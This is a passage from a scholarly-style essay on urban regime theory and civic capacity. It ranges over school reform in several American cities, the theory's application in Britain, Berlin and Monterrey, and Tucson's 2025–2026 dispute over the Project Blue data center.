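The definition makes this mistake easy, since civic mobilization is both something people do and a sign of what they are able to do. Page (2014) notes in *A Strategic Framework for Building Civic Capacity* that the joint commitments that make up civic capacity are, in their strongest form, a sustained set of programs run by public and private organizations. By that standard, a city can be said to have the capacity for an ambitious agenda only after it has carried one out.

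The 2001 book has one chapter on civic mobilization and another on its relation to policy effort, in an attempt to keep the two apart. But the teams asked about cooperation and current reforms in the same interviews, and someone proud of a reform would probably give a generous account of the cooperation behind it. *Civic capacity in educational reform efforts* (2011) compares an emerging and an established regime in two Rust Belt cities, and describes a regime's engagement, purpose and civic capacity as interdependent. That is probably realistic, but it means a single round of interviews can't show which came first.

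Marschall and Shah's measures are less circular in this respect, because people can agree about a problem without doing anything about it. However, the newspaper articles they used come from about the same time as the interviews, so the measures cannot show that agreement produced support for reform. People may have agreed because a popular reform was already succeeding.

One way to avoid the problem is to rate cities in one period and see what they accomplish in the next. The follow-up study of Pittsburgh, Boston and St. Louis comes closest to this. The ratings for the years up to 1997 correctly predicted that St. Louis would continue to struggle and that Boston would do fairly well, but they were wrong about Pittsburgh, at least until 2005. Researchers could also measure what exists before any school reform begins, such as permanent staff, regular meetings between sectors, and money that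 a coalition can spend without asking anyone. The Allegheny Conference had staff for its work on many local problems, so counting them would not assume that the schools had improved.

### Chicago, Philadelphia and Detroit

Dorothy Shipps, a historian of school reform in Chicago, argued that the capacity a city needs depends on the kind of reform it pursues, because each kind requires different partners. She adopted the idea of an employment regime and distinguished it from regimes that aim to improve teaching, give parents and communities more authority, or make schools compete for students.

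In 1988 the Illinois legislature gave elected councils at individual Chicago schools substantial authority over budgets and staff, and in 1995 it gave Mayor Richard M. Daley control of the whole system. Reformers were strong enough to win two opposite changes in who governed the schools, but neither law could make thousands of teachers better at their work. For that, the reformers needed the teachers' help.

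Pennsylvania took over Philadelphia's schools in 2001 and replaced the school board with a commission of three members chosen by the governor and two by the mayor. Gold, Simon and colleagues interviewed more than 65 civic leaders and district administrators for Research for Action and found more organizations involved with the schools than ever before. The district eventually spent a quarter of its operating budget on contracts with outside groups. The number of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, rose from 41 to 62 by 2009.

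Yet the researchers thought this growth in participation had done little for civic capacity and in some ways harmed it. The commissioners settled their differences in private, and one senior official said people in the district generally regarded civic engagement as "nice, but not essential". Community groups worked for the district as contractors, which made it harder for them to question its policies. A downtown group that wanted more school choices for middle-class families did well, as did an organization promoting choice for Black families, because both had influential contacts and goals that suited the district. Young people who wanted good small high schools in three poor neighborhoods had to struggle for attention.

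For a few years the takeover looked successful. The public was patient, and the district reported better results in the early grades, which seems to count against the view that improvement requires civic capacity. But in 2007 the district announced a deficit that grew from more than $100 million in February to $182 million by May. Parents and community groups attacked the district's spending and its years of making decisions in private, rather than joining it in asking the state for more money. Gold and colleagues conclude that the public had been willing to wait for results but had never broadly supported the reforms.

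Detroit came second in Marschall and Shah's ranking of the early 1990s, but Leanne Kang's study of the city, *Reforma de la educación urbana en tiempos wicked* (2023), suggests that cooperation could not achieve much there once local people had lost control of the schools. Kang used a framework developed by Page, who had studied growth and transportation in Seattle and argued that civic capacity depends on informal networks, formal institutions and leadership. She compared successive school regimes and found that those that put more effort into building civic capacity did not necessarily get the policies they wanted. Kang attributes this partly to decades of market-based reform, which had gutted local control.

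The original project's researchers compared cities as if the main question were whether local people could work together. Detroit raises a problem they could largely ignore, which is that people may cooperate very well and still have little to decide if a state can replace the school board, or if families and money move to schools outside the district's control.

### What a count of decisions would miss

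A researcher who used Robert Dahl's decisional method in Washington in the mid-1990s would have found many proposals that won approval. Henig lists a bilingual program at one elementary school, a Montessori program at another, tougher graduation standards, and high school academies for careers in health, public service and transportation. Over forty schools had special permission to make some of their own policies.

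But the central administration rarely evaluated the programs and often could not even identify all of them. In November 1996 the financial control board that Congress had created for Washington gave the schools "an absolute F" and fired the superintendent. Henig worried that the board's reforms would also fade once its attention moved elsewhere, unless people in the city were prepared to take them over.

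The civic capacity interviews, despite their faults, covered the people who would have to do that. They recorded whether business, community groups, local government and school administrators saw themselves as participants, and whether they understood the problem in the same way. A count of decisions leaves this out because nobody votes on it. For St. Louis in 2003, such a count would show four reformers winning four seats. In interviews there about ten years earlier, only 58 percent of people in those four groups, on average, had named their own group as important to the schools.

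## London and other cities abroad: how far the regime concept travels

American states usually take over a city's schools or finances only in a crisis. In many other countries, national governments routinely set local taxes, pay for most local services and choose which projects to fund. Researchers who applied urban regime theory abroad therefore had to ask whether coalitions like Atlanta's could form where city governments had less to decide and local business had less to offer them.

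Wood (2004), in *Domesticating Urban Theory?*, dates the first British uses of the American theories to the late 1980s. Conservative governments were then giving businesspeople seats on public boards and copying American programs. Davies (1999), in *Urban Regime Theory in Critical Perspective*, describes how ministers and officials visited the United States, admired a federal grant that used public money to attract private investment to run-down areas, and introduced a British version. Because Britain was importing American institutions, it seemed reasonable to look for American-style coalitions there too.

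### More cities, fewer features

The political scientist Giovanni Sartori explained in 1970 why this kind of borrowing easily goes wrong. A concept can cover more cases only if its definition requires fewer features. Suppose a definition of "regime" has four requirements, and half of 1,600 cities meet each one, independently of the others. Then 100 cities meet all four. Dropping one requirement raises the number to 200, and keeping only one raises it to 800. But a researcher who knows only that a city fits the one-requirement definition knows one thing about it instead of four.

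Concept stretching means applying a concept to cases that lack its defining features until it no longer distinguishes anything. Because the name stays the same, readers may assume that the earlier findings apply to the new cases. A broad definition does no harm if the researcher makes clear how little it requires.

Davies gives the example of Alan DiGaetano and John Klemanski, who in 1993 broadened "regime" to include arrangements entirely within government. They could then call a British council a regime even though its members and departments disagreed about whether the city should grow. Davies objected that regime theory explains how separate organizations come to depend on each other, and that this was not happening inside the council.

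Mossberger and Stoker (2001), in *The evolution of urban regime theory*, feared that such uses would make the concept meaningless. They complained that researchers assumed every city had a regime instead of checking whether it did. To make checking possible, they set out four core features of a regime. The table applies these to Atlanta, a clear case, and to Leeds, where Peter John and Alistair Cole detected signs of an "incipient" regime in 1998.

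| Core feature | Atlanta, from 1946 | Leeds in the 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partners from inside and outside government, including business | Mayors, downtown business leaders and Black middle-class organizations | The council and the Chamber of Commerce, with two bodies that central government had created |
| Partners combine resources to do what none could do alone | Votes, investment, credit and legal authority | Uncertain: the partners shared objectives, but this does not show what each contributed |
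| An identifiable agenda that reflects who the partners are | Downtown rebuilding and negotiated desegregation | Partly: the city and business agreed on aims, while national policy influenced both |
| Cooperation that lasts | Several decades and several mayors | Since 1990, or eight years when John and Cole published |

Leeds is a doubtful example of a regime, mainly because so much depended on central government. One partner, an urban development corporation, closed during the decade. A council cannot build a lasting coalition around an organization that ministers may abolish, though the council and the Chamber could have continued without the corporation.

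The requirement that business take part is the most debatable of the four. If a council, a trade union and a housing cooperative built apartments together for thirty years, they would have plenty of governing capacity, but they would not be a regime under this definition. Stone's 2001 list of essentials, which Smith quotes, consists of an agenda that identifies the coalition, a fairly stable group of members, and arrangements that direct resources to the agenda. Business participation is not on the list. Mossberger and Stoker had good reason to expect business to matter nearly always in a market economy, but that is better treated as a prediction than as part of the definition.

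### Organic, instrumental and symbolic regimes

Stoker and Mossberger had earlier tried to broaden the theory. In *Urban Regime Theory in Comparative Perspective* (1994), they argued that without a common framework, researchers can only describe one unique city after another. They thought that partners everywhere have to overcome problems of collective action but that their motives differ between countries, so they classified regimes largely by what holds the partners together.

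In an organic regime, people share traditions and a sense of place, and mostly want to keep things as they are. A prosperous small town might have one. In an instrumental regime, such as Atlanta's, partners cooperate on particular projects in return for selective incentives. A symbolic regime forms when a city wants to change its direction or image. Its partners may not yet agree on much, so they rely on slogans, events and other symbols to attract support.

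Laura Misener and Daniel Mason used the typology in 2008 to compare Edmonton, Manchester and Melbourne, which were all trying to grow by hosting major sports events. They found a regime in each city and classified all three as symbolic. But the geographer Kevin Ward had followed a group of property owners in Manchester who campaigned to change how the city marketed itself and disbanded soon after they succeeded. Wood concludes that this group lacked the coherence and staying power of a regime. Both judgments may be right, since the researchers studied different coalitions, but they show that whether a researcher finds a regime depends heavily on which group they follow.

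### Six London boroughs

In London, researchers could compare several governments within one city. It had no citywide government between 1986 and 2000. Rydin, Thornley and colleagues (2002) describe how this left the 32 boroughs and the Corporation of the City of London to deal with waste, transport and planning. Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues (1999) studied six of the boroughs in the early to mid-1990s in *Regime politics in London local government*.

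They described regimes by eight characteristics but did not require all eight. The more of them a governing coalition had, the more it counted as a regime. This avoids arbitrarily excluding a coalition that has seven of the eight. But if six were enough, 37 different combinations would qualify, and two coalitions with six characteristics each might share only four. If five were enough, two coalitions with five each might share only two. Sartori disliked turning differences of kind into differences of degree in this way, because researchers can end up using one word for things that have little in common.

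Dowding and colleagues concluded that three of the six boroughs had regimes, each of a different type, and that the other three were failed regimes. All six worked under the same national laws and party system, yet neighboring boroughs had different outcomes. British institutions may have made regimes harder to form, but they did not determine whether a borough had one.

The evidence that these three were regimes in Stone's sense is weaker. A few years in the early 1990s is a short time to judge whether a coalition lasts, whereas Stone's study of Atlanta covered more than four decades. The political scientist Alan Harding also cited the London study as an example of British research that focused on public authorities and paid too little attention to private interests. If he was right, the boroughs that succeeded may have had capable councils with a consistent program, which does not require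 a regime.

### Partnerships that central government paid for

In the 1990s British ministers distributed much of the money for reviving poor areas through competitions, first City Challenge and later the Single Regeneration Budget. They expected councils to bid jointly with local businesspeople. Davies studied the results in the coal town of Barnsley, the coal and steel town of Rotherham, the port city of Hull, and North East Lincolnshire, which includes the ports of Grimsby and Immingham.

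Hull had been slow to cooperate with business, but financial penalties pushed it into a formal partnership within two years. Rotherham had started early but had to reorganize because the government wasn't satisfied with its approach. Barnsley's leaders worked out what ministers wanted and set up a partnership without waiting for a penalty. In North East Lincolnshire, regional officials thought too few businesspeople were taking part and blamed the council rather than the businesses that had stayed away.

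These partnerships resembled regimes in that council leaders and executives sat on the same boards and approved a common strategy. But the strategies were almost identical from place to place, which is hard to explain if each reflected what local partners wanted and could contribute. Business put in little money. It also had little to gain directly, because companies on the boards could not benefit from the project funds. The rule was a sensible precaution against corruption, but it removed the contracts and fees that had made redevelopment easy to organize in New Haven.

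Davies called the hope of finding regimes in such partnerships "a pipe dream", but he did not think government money alone explained them. These councils had watched mines, steelworks or docks decline, and several had decided before City Challenge began that recovery would depend on private investment. This gave them a reason to seek business partners, although most local firms felt no similar need to work with the council.

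Partnerships worked better when they were further from the competitions. Those that promoted the Humber ports or the local chemical industry each had between 12 and 20 subscribing firms, which helped to manage them. Davies found some regime-like cooperation here, but only in isolated projects. These examples suggest that British businesspeople would work with councils if they could see what they would gain, and that the official partnerships gave them little reason to.

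Davies acknowledged that the partnerships were still young. All four places also depended on regeneration money, so they cannot show whether towns without it would have built stronger coalitions of their own. Davies (2002) later argued in *The Governance of Urban Regeneration* that central government was becoming more influential in local affairs. He found more hierarchy than networking in British regeneration, although many scholars then believed that voluntary networks were replacing orders from above.

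### What business can offer a city

British councils needed local firms less than American cities did, partly because of the tax system. In an American city, a new office tower usually adds to the property taxes that pay for schools and police. English councils also collected a tax on business property, but from 1990 the money went into a national pool, which central government shared out by population. If a company expanded in a town of 250,000 people, in a country of 50 million, and paid an extra £1 million a year, the town would get back about £5,000. Davies notes that councils without this financial pressure sometimes turned developers down, as Hull did over a building that mattered to local people.

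Land ownership affects the bargain too. New Haven needed Yale as a willing buyer for Oak Street. In China the state owns urban land, so a local government can lease sites to developers and spend the proceeds on roads or transit. Developers there still bring money and expertise, but the government already controls the land, which an American mayor would first have to acquire.

Strong parties can replace other partners. Atlanta's white mayors needed Black churches and colleges to organize voters, while a council leader with a disciplined party has party members to do this and can usually rely on the party's votes in council. The geographer Keith Bassett argued that regime theory assumes links among local interests, whereas in Britain the links up and down political hierarchies matter more. For example, a council leader who wants a new road may get further by persuading a minister than the local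 bank.

When central government pays for most of what a city does, a firm may help the council most by adding its name to an application for government funding. The council still has reason to care about business because its residents need jobs. But a bank that could have stopped a project in Atlanta by refusing a loan has much less influence over a project that the national treasury finances.

### Berlin and Monterrey

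Berlin had weak business organizations and strong public authorities. Elizabeth Strom, whose 1996 study Davies cites, called the German private sector's weakness as an organized political force "extreme". She found that the national state still had the decisive influence on local policy, even as the economy became more international. West Berlin's history probably weakened business there further, because few large companies wanted headquarters in an enclave surrounded by East Germany. In 1991 the federal parliament made perhaps the most important decision about the city's future when it voted to move the seat of government there from Bonn.

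Monterrey, in northern Mexico, seems a more promising place to look for a regime, since it is an industrial city with large, long-established companies. In *Régimen urbano*, Bassols Ricárdez (2021) looks back on a study he and his colleagues carried out there between 2002 and 2005, the first in Mexico to use regime theory. They compared four metropolitan municipalities with very different party politics: Monterrey itself, Garza García, Apodaca and García.

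Bassols Ricárdez describes power in metropolitan areas like this one as scattered. Municipalities, the state and federal governments, and business groups pursue different agendas, and no mayor can impose a common one. He thinks mayors in the United States and Canada have more room to bargain with business and offer selective incentives. Mexican mayors at the time also served only three years and could not run for immediate reelection, so a company planning a ten-year project had reason to seek a more reliable partner. The governing party also tends to dominate civic organizations in Mexican cities, which makes it harder for them to contribute as independent partners.

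Berlin thus had authority and public money but few organized business partners for a governing coalition, while Monterrey had powerful companies but no local government that could represent the whole area. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence from Latin America is thin. Bassols Ricárdez admits that researchers there never studied the theory in depth, partly because the region's universities followed other intellectual traditions. He still thinks it could be useful if Latin American scholars adapted it to their own cities instead of waiting for a version from the north.

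### Why executives took part

Harding explained the disappointing results in Britain differently. He thought researchers had borrowed the American vocabulary without testing the American propositions. They had written about official boards but neglected landowners, informal dealings and how coalitions sustain themselves. Wood responded by turning to studies that did examine business directly.

The American theories imply that firms with a large stake in a place, and no easy way to leave it, will be active in its politics. But Wood points out that a firm that depends heavily on a place may take its case to the national government instead, as a major property developer in Orange County, California, did, and that executives may join in local politics even when their firms have little at stake.

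Bassett found that business leaders in Bristol expected few direct benefits for their firms but were tired of the city's complacency and felt they should give something back. In Glasgow, most members of a club for attracting investment did not depend on the local economy and took part only occasionally. Manchester's property owners came closest to the American pattern, but their group later disbanded.

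Wood and two colleagues then studied three struggling industrial towns in northern and central England, interviewing 34 businesspeople and 20 representatives of business organizations, partnerships and government. Some executives had a financial reason to be involved, but many spoke of duty or attachment to the town. One said anyone who cut him in half would find Barnsley written inside. Not all of them wanted growth. A manager at a large manufacturer thought a local recession would probably help because it would make workers easier to find, and other firms worried that new employers would push up wages and take their staff.

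Interviews with executives are weak evidence of their motives, since few would tell a researcher that they sat on a public board to raise the value of their land. Civic pride is also less of a problem for Stone than for Molotch, since Stone had allowed for such motives. The disagreement about growth is more damaging, because firms that profit from high unemployment and firms that want more customers will struggle to agree on an agenda, whatever their motives. But declining towns are among the least likely places to have a regime, and many declining American towns would presumably fail the same test.

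Wood concluded from these cases that American concepts explained little abroad even when researchers asked the right questions. Mossberger and Stoker, like Harding, wanted researchers abroad to use the concepts more carefully, but Wood saw little point in this. He also wondered whether American executives had more complicated motives than the theories allow. If so, the British studies had revealed a weakness in how the theories explain American cities too.

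Wood preferred the strategic-relational approach of Bob Jessop and Colin Hay, which studies how people plan and learn within institutions that favor some groups and strategies over others. The approach suits Britain, where the state invited business onto boards and businesspeople then demanded more money and freedom than ministers had intended to give. Wood conceded that research had yet to show that the approach was useful. Other scholars kept using regime analysis. Holman (2007), in *Following the signs*, applied it to another British case and argued that its usefulness depends on what researchers examine, how they examine it, and how local government works there.

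### Comparing many American cities at once

Most of this evidence comes from studies of one or a few cities, where it is easy to find a story that fits. Two studies tried to explain regime types across more cities, but only in the United States. They therefore test whether the theory can explain differences between American cities, not whether it works abroad.

In *Explaining U.S. Urban Regimes*, Kilburn (2004) used published case studies of 14 cities to ask why some had progressive regimes while others had development or caretaker (maintenance) regimes. He examined two market conditions, the city's tax base and the mobility of local capital, and two democratic conditions, civic participation and elections by ward. He used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions associated with an outcome. No single condition was necessary or sufficient for a progressive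 regime, but three combinations of market and democratic conditions accounted for the progressive cities.

Kilburn's result fits the idea that neither economics nor politics alone determines a city's program. But four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, which is more than the number of cities. If nearly every city has its own combination, a researcher can always find some set of combinations that matches the results. The three combinations Kilburn found would be more convincing if they correctly predicted the regimes of cities he had not used. He also had to rely on the judgments made in the case studies, which may not have used "regime" in the same sense.

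de Socio (2007), in *Business community structures and urban regimes*, collected new data on 24 cities. He recorded which major organizations shared directors, then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups things that tend to vary together, to find typical patterns. Three patterns emerged, each with a different mix of businesses and social organizations, and they broadly resembled development, caretaker and progressive regimes. When he compared each city with the three patterns, the best match was generally the type that earlier case studies had given it.

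This is stronger evidence than Kilburn's in one respect, because a researcher can count shared directors without first deciding what kind of regime a city has. It suggests that "business" is too broad a category, and that a city's policies may depend on whether its executives come from, for example, real estate or manufacturing. But a banker who sits on a museum's board may not have contributed to anything the city does. Governing arrangements may also affect which companies stay in a city, so the pattern of shared directors could be partly a result of the regime.

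### Keep the definition, drop the label or date the theory

Mossberger and Stoker would respond to the difficulties of applying the concept abroad by keeping a strict definition. Researchers could then report that most British partnerships are not regimes, and this would be a finding rather than a problem for the theory. But the strict definition is less useful for describing what those partnerships are, and scholars in Berlin or Monterrey may see little value in repeatedly reporting that a city lacks an American institution.

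Dowding thinks the name we give these arrangements matters less than how they work. He argues that as researchers added more types of regime, their work became more descriptive and explained less. He would rather examine each arrangement and ask how its members solved the ordinary problems of collective action. In Rotherham, for example, one would ask why a steel company's manager attended partnership meetings, what would have happened if he had stopped, and who would have noticed. These questions make sense in any country, but even many answers about particular managers may not explain how a city is governed.

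In *Can Urban Regimes Travel in Time and Space?*, Pierre (2014) argues that the theory is rooted in the industrial-era United States because it relies on how governments and companies typically behaved there. He argues that it does not account for changes in the relations between levels of government, economic globalization, or new kinds of participants and issues. Stone and Whelan had already tied the concept more explicitly to its historical context. Pierre recommends urban governance theory, which makes fewer assumptions about who acts and why. It should apply more widely, but by Sartori's rule it will also predict less about any particular city.

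Pierre's objection has force even within the United States, where state governments have become more active in local affairs. The political scientist Domingo Morel would keep regime theory but add governors and other state officials to it. He distinguishes cities whose leaders work closely with the state from those that face unwanted or hostile state policies.

A similar approach would work for much of Britain. Hull lacks Atlanta's particular partners, but one can still ask what resources an agenda requires and who controls them. In Hull, it was often a government department in London. Jonathan Davies, one of the theory's most persistent critics, still used it in *Between Realism and Revolt*, together with ideas from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, to compare how Athens, Baltimore, Barcelona, Leicester, Montreal, Nantes and Greater Dandenong in Melbourne were governed in the years of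 austerity after the 2008 financial crisis.

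## Tucson and the disputes over AI data centers

In the summer of 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, had to decide whether to help build Project Blue, a data center planned just outside the city. Data centers are complexes of buildings full of computer servers, and companies need many more of these complexes to run cloud services and AI. Hundreds of residents came to public meetings to oppose the project. On August 6 the council voted unanimously to end negotiations.

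The title of the Tucson Agenda newsletter's report on the vote, *RIP Project Blue*, was premature. Sixteen months later, the site had wells and cleared ground, and the developer said it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The city had neither annexed the land nor supplied the project with water, as the council had decided, but that was not enough to stop the project.

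This was a dispute among people, companies and governments about AI infrastructure, and it does not show AI systems exercising power. It is unclear how much of Project Blue would serve AI, since that depends on its eventual users, and the city said the main purpose of data centers was cloud computing. But the case is a recent example of opponents winning a visible dispute while others controlled most of what the project needed.

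### A sale before the debate

The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted 290 acres of county-owned land near the Pima County fairgrounds, outside Tucson's limits in an area set aside for industry. A 2023 county memo named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, as the eventual user, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The public learned of Amazon's role much later because local governments had signed nondisclosure agreements.

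The City of Tucson's fact page, *Project Blue*, concedes that these nondisclosure agreements left a "communication void". It defends them on the grounds that companies looking for a site don't want competitors to learn their plans, so a government that refuses to sign may never get to talk to them. This is the competition between places that Molotch described, with secrecy as part of what a place offers. The secrecy also kept residents from organizing against the project while officials were still deciding whether to pursue it.

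On June 17, 2025, the county's Board of Supervisors rezoned the land and voted 3 to 2 to sell it to Beale. The sale depended on Tucson annexing the land, which Beale wanted because annexation would give the project access to city water. The county had already committed itself by the time the city held its first public meeting on the project in July. Council member Lane Santa Cruz complained that city staff had brought the proposal to the council just before its summer recess.

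### What Tucson would have received

Beale promised to invest $3.6 billion in the first phase, including $2.4 billion for equipment. A consultant hired by the regional chamber of commerce, together with the city and county, estimated that this phase would produce $250 million in taxes over ten years: $97 million for the city, $60 million for the county and $93 million for the state. Beale would also have paid more than $100 million to expand the city's system for reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater.

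The consultant expected 3,000 construction jobs and, by 2029, 180 permanent ones paying an average of $64,000. That is $20 million of investment for each permanent job and a yearly payroll of about $11.5 million. The tax revenue was therefore a much better argument for Project Blue than the permanent jobs. Molotch's objection that local growth mostly moves jobs between places applies here too, since the estimate counts positions at the site and doesn't show how many would go to Tucson residents without work. The construction jobs mattered to local unions, though, and even Kevin Dahl, a council member who had long opposed the project, said it would have been a boon to them.

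Water was the biggest worry in Tucson, a desert city. The first phase would have used drinking water for cooling for up to two years, then switched to reclaimed water. At full size, two sites together would have used about 1,910 acre-feet a year, or 6 percent of the city's reclaimed supply. That is roughly as much water as 7,600 Tucson households use in a year. Beale would have had to replace all of that water, either through its own conservation projects or by paying the city about $750 per acre-foot. The city manager, Tim Thomure, argued that the water supply could handle the demand.

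About 800 people came to one public meeting and more than 1,000 to another, most of them loudly opposed to the data center. Opponents had organized as the No Desert Data Center Coalition. When the council voted, members gave several reasons besides water for their votes. Paul Cunningham said nobody could guarantee that residents wouldn't pay part of the cost of supplying the site with electricity. Nikki Lee, whose ward was to include the site, cited distrust of government and technology companies, and fear of how fast AI was moving.

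### How Beale went around the city

The council had stopped the annexation, but Beale still had its agreement to buy the county's land, as AZ Luminaria, a local news site, noted on the day of the vote. Two days later, Beale canceled the expansion of the reclaimed water system (Beale Infrastructure, 2025). By the end of the month, AZ Luminaria (2025) reported, the company was talking to Tucson Electric Power (TEP), the private utility that serves the area, about supplying the project anyway.

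Beale Infrastructure then replaced water cooling with a closed-loop system that uses air. In a statement, the company said it had developed this design in partnership with the county supervisors. The sale agreement still included the condition about annexation, and opponents argued that it allowed the county to refuse to complete the sale. According to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025), Beale replied that the condition protected the buyer and that the company had waived it. Matt Heinz, a supervisor who supported the project, thought the county would almost certainly end up in court if it backed out.

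TEP's agreement to supply the developer with electricity needed approval from the Arizona Corporation Commission, the elected body that regulates the state's utilities, which approved it 4 to 1 on December 3, 2025. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2025) presented the decision as protecting other customers, and its vice chair, Nick Myers, said that growth must pay for growth. The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, challenged the approval in court. *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, explains that one provision lets TEP and Beale set rate schedules between themselves, which Mayes considers unconstitutional because only the commission may set rates. Her appeal seeks to remove that provision, so even if she wins, the data center could still get power.

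Schutte (2026) reported in *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10* that site work was under way by April 2026. A company called Bobcat Tucson Water owns the project's wells and has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year.

| What the project needed | Original plan | After the rejection | Could the city withhold it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land | 290 acres from Pima County | The same land | No |
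| Permission to build | County rezoning, then annexation and city zoning | County rezoning | Only the annexation |
| Water | City utility, mostly reclaimed water | Air cooling, with private wells for other uses | Yes, but Beale found a substitute |
| Electricity | TEP | TEP, with state approval | No |
| Money | Beale, with Amazon as the expected user | Beale, which had to find another user | No |

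Tucson controlled water that the project seemed to need, but the developer could do without it, which was hard for the council to know in advance. Dahl recalled asking whether water was the only way to cool the servers and being told that it was. If that had been true, the council's veto would have been much more effective. A veto over one resource is weaker when there are alternatives to it, and in Tucson the developers understood those alternatives best.

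### What the rejection changed

The vote changed the project. The permits would cover 96 acre-feet of water, about as much as 380 households use, compared with 7,600 households under the old plan. This comparison exaggerates the saving a little because the larger figure included a second site. The new wells also pump groundwater, whereas the old plan relied mainly on treated wastewater, and air cooling usually takes more electricity. But the change was an improvement for residents who mainly feared that the data center would use up the city's water, and they got it by refusing an offer that officials had described as responsible.

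The Daily Star reported in December 2025 that Amazon had also withdrawn after the change in cooling, and that Beale was in talks with Meta. The first phase had been due to open in 2027, so the project was running at least a year late.

By refusing to annex the site, the city gave up the new water pipes and tax revenue that the consultant had estimated at $97 million over ten years. It also gave up the draft agreement, which would have let Tucson cap the project's water use, charge extra for any excess and shut off the supply if Beale didn't pay. Tucson residents are still TEP customers, so Cunningham's worry about their bills is as relevant as it was before the vote.

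Pima County negotiated separately from the city. AZBEX, a construction industry publication, reports that the supervisors approved an agreement under which Beale would give $15 million to the community and match all of the project's electricity use with renewable energy, partly by buying credits. Of the $15 million, $5 million was for science and technology education, and the rest would come only in later phases. The county was better placed than the city to obtain these terms because it owned the land, although it had already agreed to sell it. The supervisors might have got more if they had held out for these terms before June 17.

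It is unclear whether Tucson would have done better by negotiating. The council could have made air cooling a condition of annexation, and then kept the taxes and the power to enforce the agreement. But Beale had told the council that air cooling was impossible, and the company may have changed its mind only because the council ended the talks.

### New rules for the next developer

At the same meeting, the council sought to regulate data centers in general by asking for new zoning rules and an ordinance on large water users (City of Tucson, *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue*, 2025). The water ordinance passed within two weeks. Copper Courier (2025) reports that anyone who wants a large amount of city water must now get the council's approval, and that the application becomes a public record. This addresses the secrecy that had angered residents. Tucson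 still did less than neighboring Marana, which had decided in 2024 that its town utility would not supply data centers with water for cooling.

The zoning rules took a year of meetings with residents and technical experts. The council adopted them 6 to 1 on August 5, 2026, according to the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026). A large data center must now be at least half a mile from homes and schools. Its developer must study the noise, show that there is enough power and water, hold public hearings and win a final council vote. Dahl said he could guarantee the present council would refuse any such project, and that a company would be crazy to try.

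Most speakers at the hearing wanted a complete ban. The city attorney's office advised against one because an Arizona law lets owners sue a city if its rules reduce the value of their property (AZ Luminaria, 2026). Supporters of a ban replied that the law has an exception for public health and safety, and council member Miranda Schubert promised to look into it.

At the hearing, Santa Cruz also asked whether the city could check that data centers obeyed the rules. Thomure answered that it was not equipped to, but that it could become so and perhaps make the operators pay. The council can pass a rule with one majority vote, but measuring noise at night for twenty years takes staff, equipment and a budget. None of these rules apply to Project Blue, which remains outside the city.

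Residents showed that they could still affect the site by other means. They complained that contractors had taken Tucson Water's supply to the site without permission. *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026) reported that a recycling business stopped supplying water to the construction crews in July 2026 after a public backlash. This was a victory for the residents, but the builders could presumably find another supplier.

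In September 2025 the county also set time limits on new nondisclosure agreements, but its lawyers concluded that it could not amend existing ones. A year later, *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) revealed that an older agreement had hidden a second proposal. In *What is Project Gravel?*, Ferguson (2026) used public records to show that county staff had spent months evaluating a data center on 160 acres near Sahuarita.

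The supervisors also wanted to end a state tax exemption for data center equipment. One supervisor's office estimated that the exemption would cost the city, county and state about $200 million. Ending it would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers of the legislature, and the county's lobbyist was not optimistic.

### From rejecting a franchise to running a utility

Public power is the best test of whether Project Blue's opponents in Tucson gained the ability to do something new. Organizers from the Democratic Socialists of America had been campaigning since October 2024 for the city to replace TEP with a city-owned utility. Project Blue helped their campaign because it made people ask who would pay for the extra electricity while TEP was already seeking a 14 percent rate increase. Cunningham, who had been undecided about public power, said the dispute had changed his mind.

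In November 2026 voters rejected Proposition 421, a new 25-year franchise agreement that would have given Tucson Electric Power (TEP) access to city streets for its lines. The final count was 90,816 to 69,102, or 56.8 percent against, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Tucson council certifies TEP franchise rejection, Reid Park Zoo tax renewal* (2026). But TEP's *Proposition 421* had said before the vote that the company would keep supplying the city whatever the result, and that customers would pay the city the same amount through utility taxes.

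When voters rejected the franchise, Tucson lost money that TEP had agreed to spend on local energy and sustainability projects if it passed. The City of Tucson's *Information on Energy Collaboration Agreement in Proposition 421* (2026) puts the commitment at $2 million a year, rising by 2 percent annually, for a total of $64 million. Voters may have thought this a poor offer from a company whose rates were going up. The vote totals don't show how many of them wanted a public utility, how many were angry about their bills and how many were thinking of data centers.

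To run its own utility, Tucson would have to acquire or build a grid, borrow the money, hire people to operate it and find enough electricity. The city's chief resilience officer, Fatima Luna, presented four possible routes and told the council that "none of them are simple", the Arizona Daily Star reported. Under one route, the city would buy the power while TEP kept running the grid, but Arizona law doesn't allow this.

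Experts also disagree about the cost of public power. According to KGUN 9's *Public power advocates aim to pack Tucson Council chambers*, the city's consultant, GDS, found that public power was possible and would be cheaper for customers. Brattle, in a study for TEP, found that taking over the company's local grid was not financially feasible. Each study suits its client, or at least many of the client's supporters, so neither settles the question. The price of TEP's grid, whether set by a court or by negotiation, would matter a great deal.

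Two weeks after the election, several residents asked the council to put a city-owned utility on the ballot. Mayor Regina Romero asked for their contact details and said she wanted a conversation. Tucson's voters would have to create a new utility. Cleveland's voters had an easier choice in 1979 because their city already owned Muny Light, and they only had to refuse to sell it.

In November 2026, the same electorate renewed a sales tax for the Reid Park Zoo for twenty years, with 73 percent in favor. But voters were continuing to fund an established zoo through a tax they were used to paying, not starting something new. Romero seemed aware of this difference when she voted against Project Blue in 2025. "We can't just say no," she said, and asked what kind of jobs residents wanted to say yes to. The opponents had more allies and experience than before, but by the end of 2026 they had not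 yet put together an answer to her question.

### Do blocked projects go elsewhere?

Project Blue stayed on the same land and went ahead without the government that had rejected it. Several other data centers were proposed nearby in the following year, which could give the impression that Tucson had pushed them onto its neighbors. Kunichoff describes how the debate spread to Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County.

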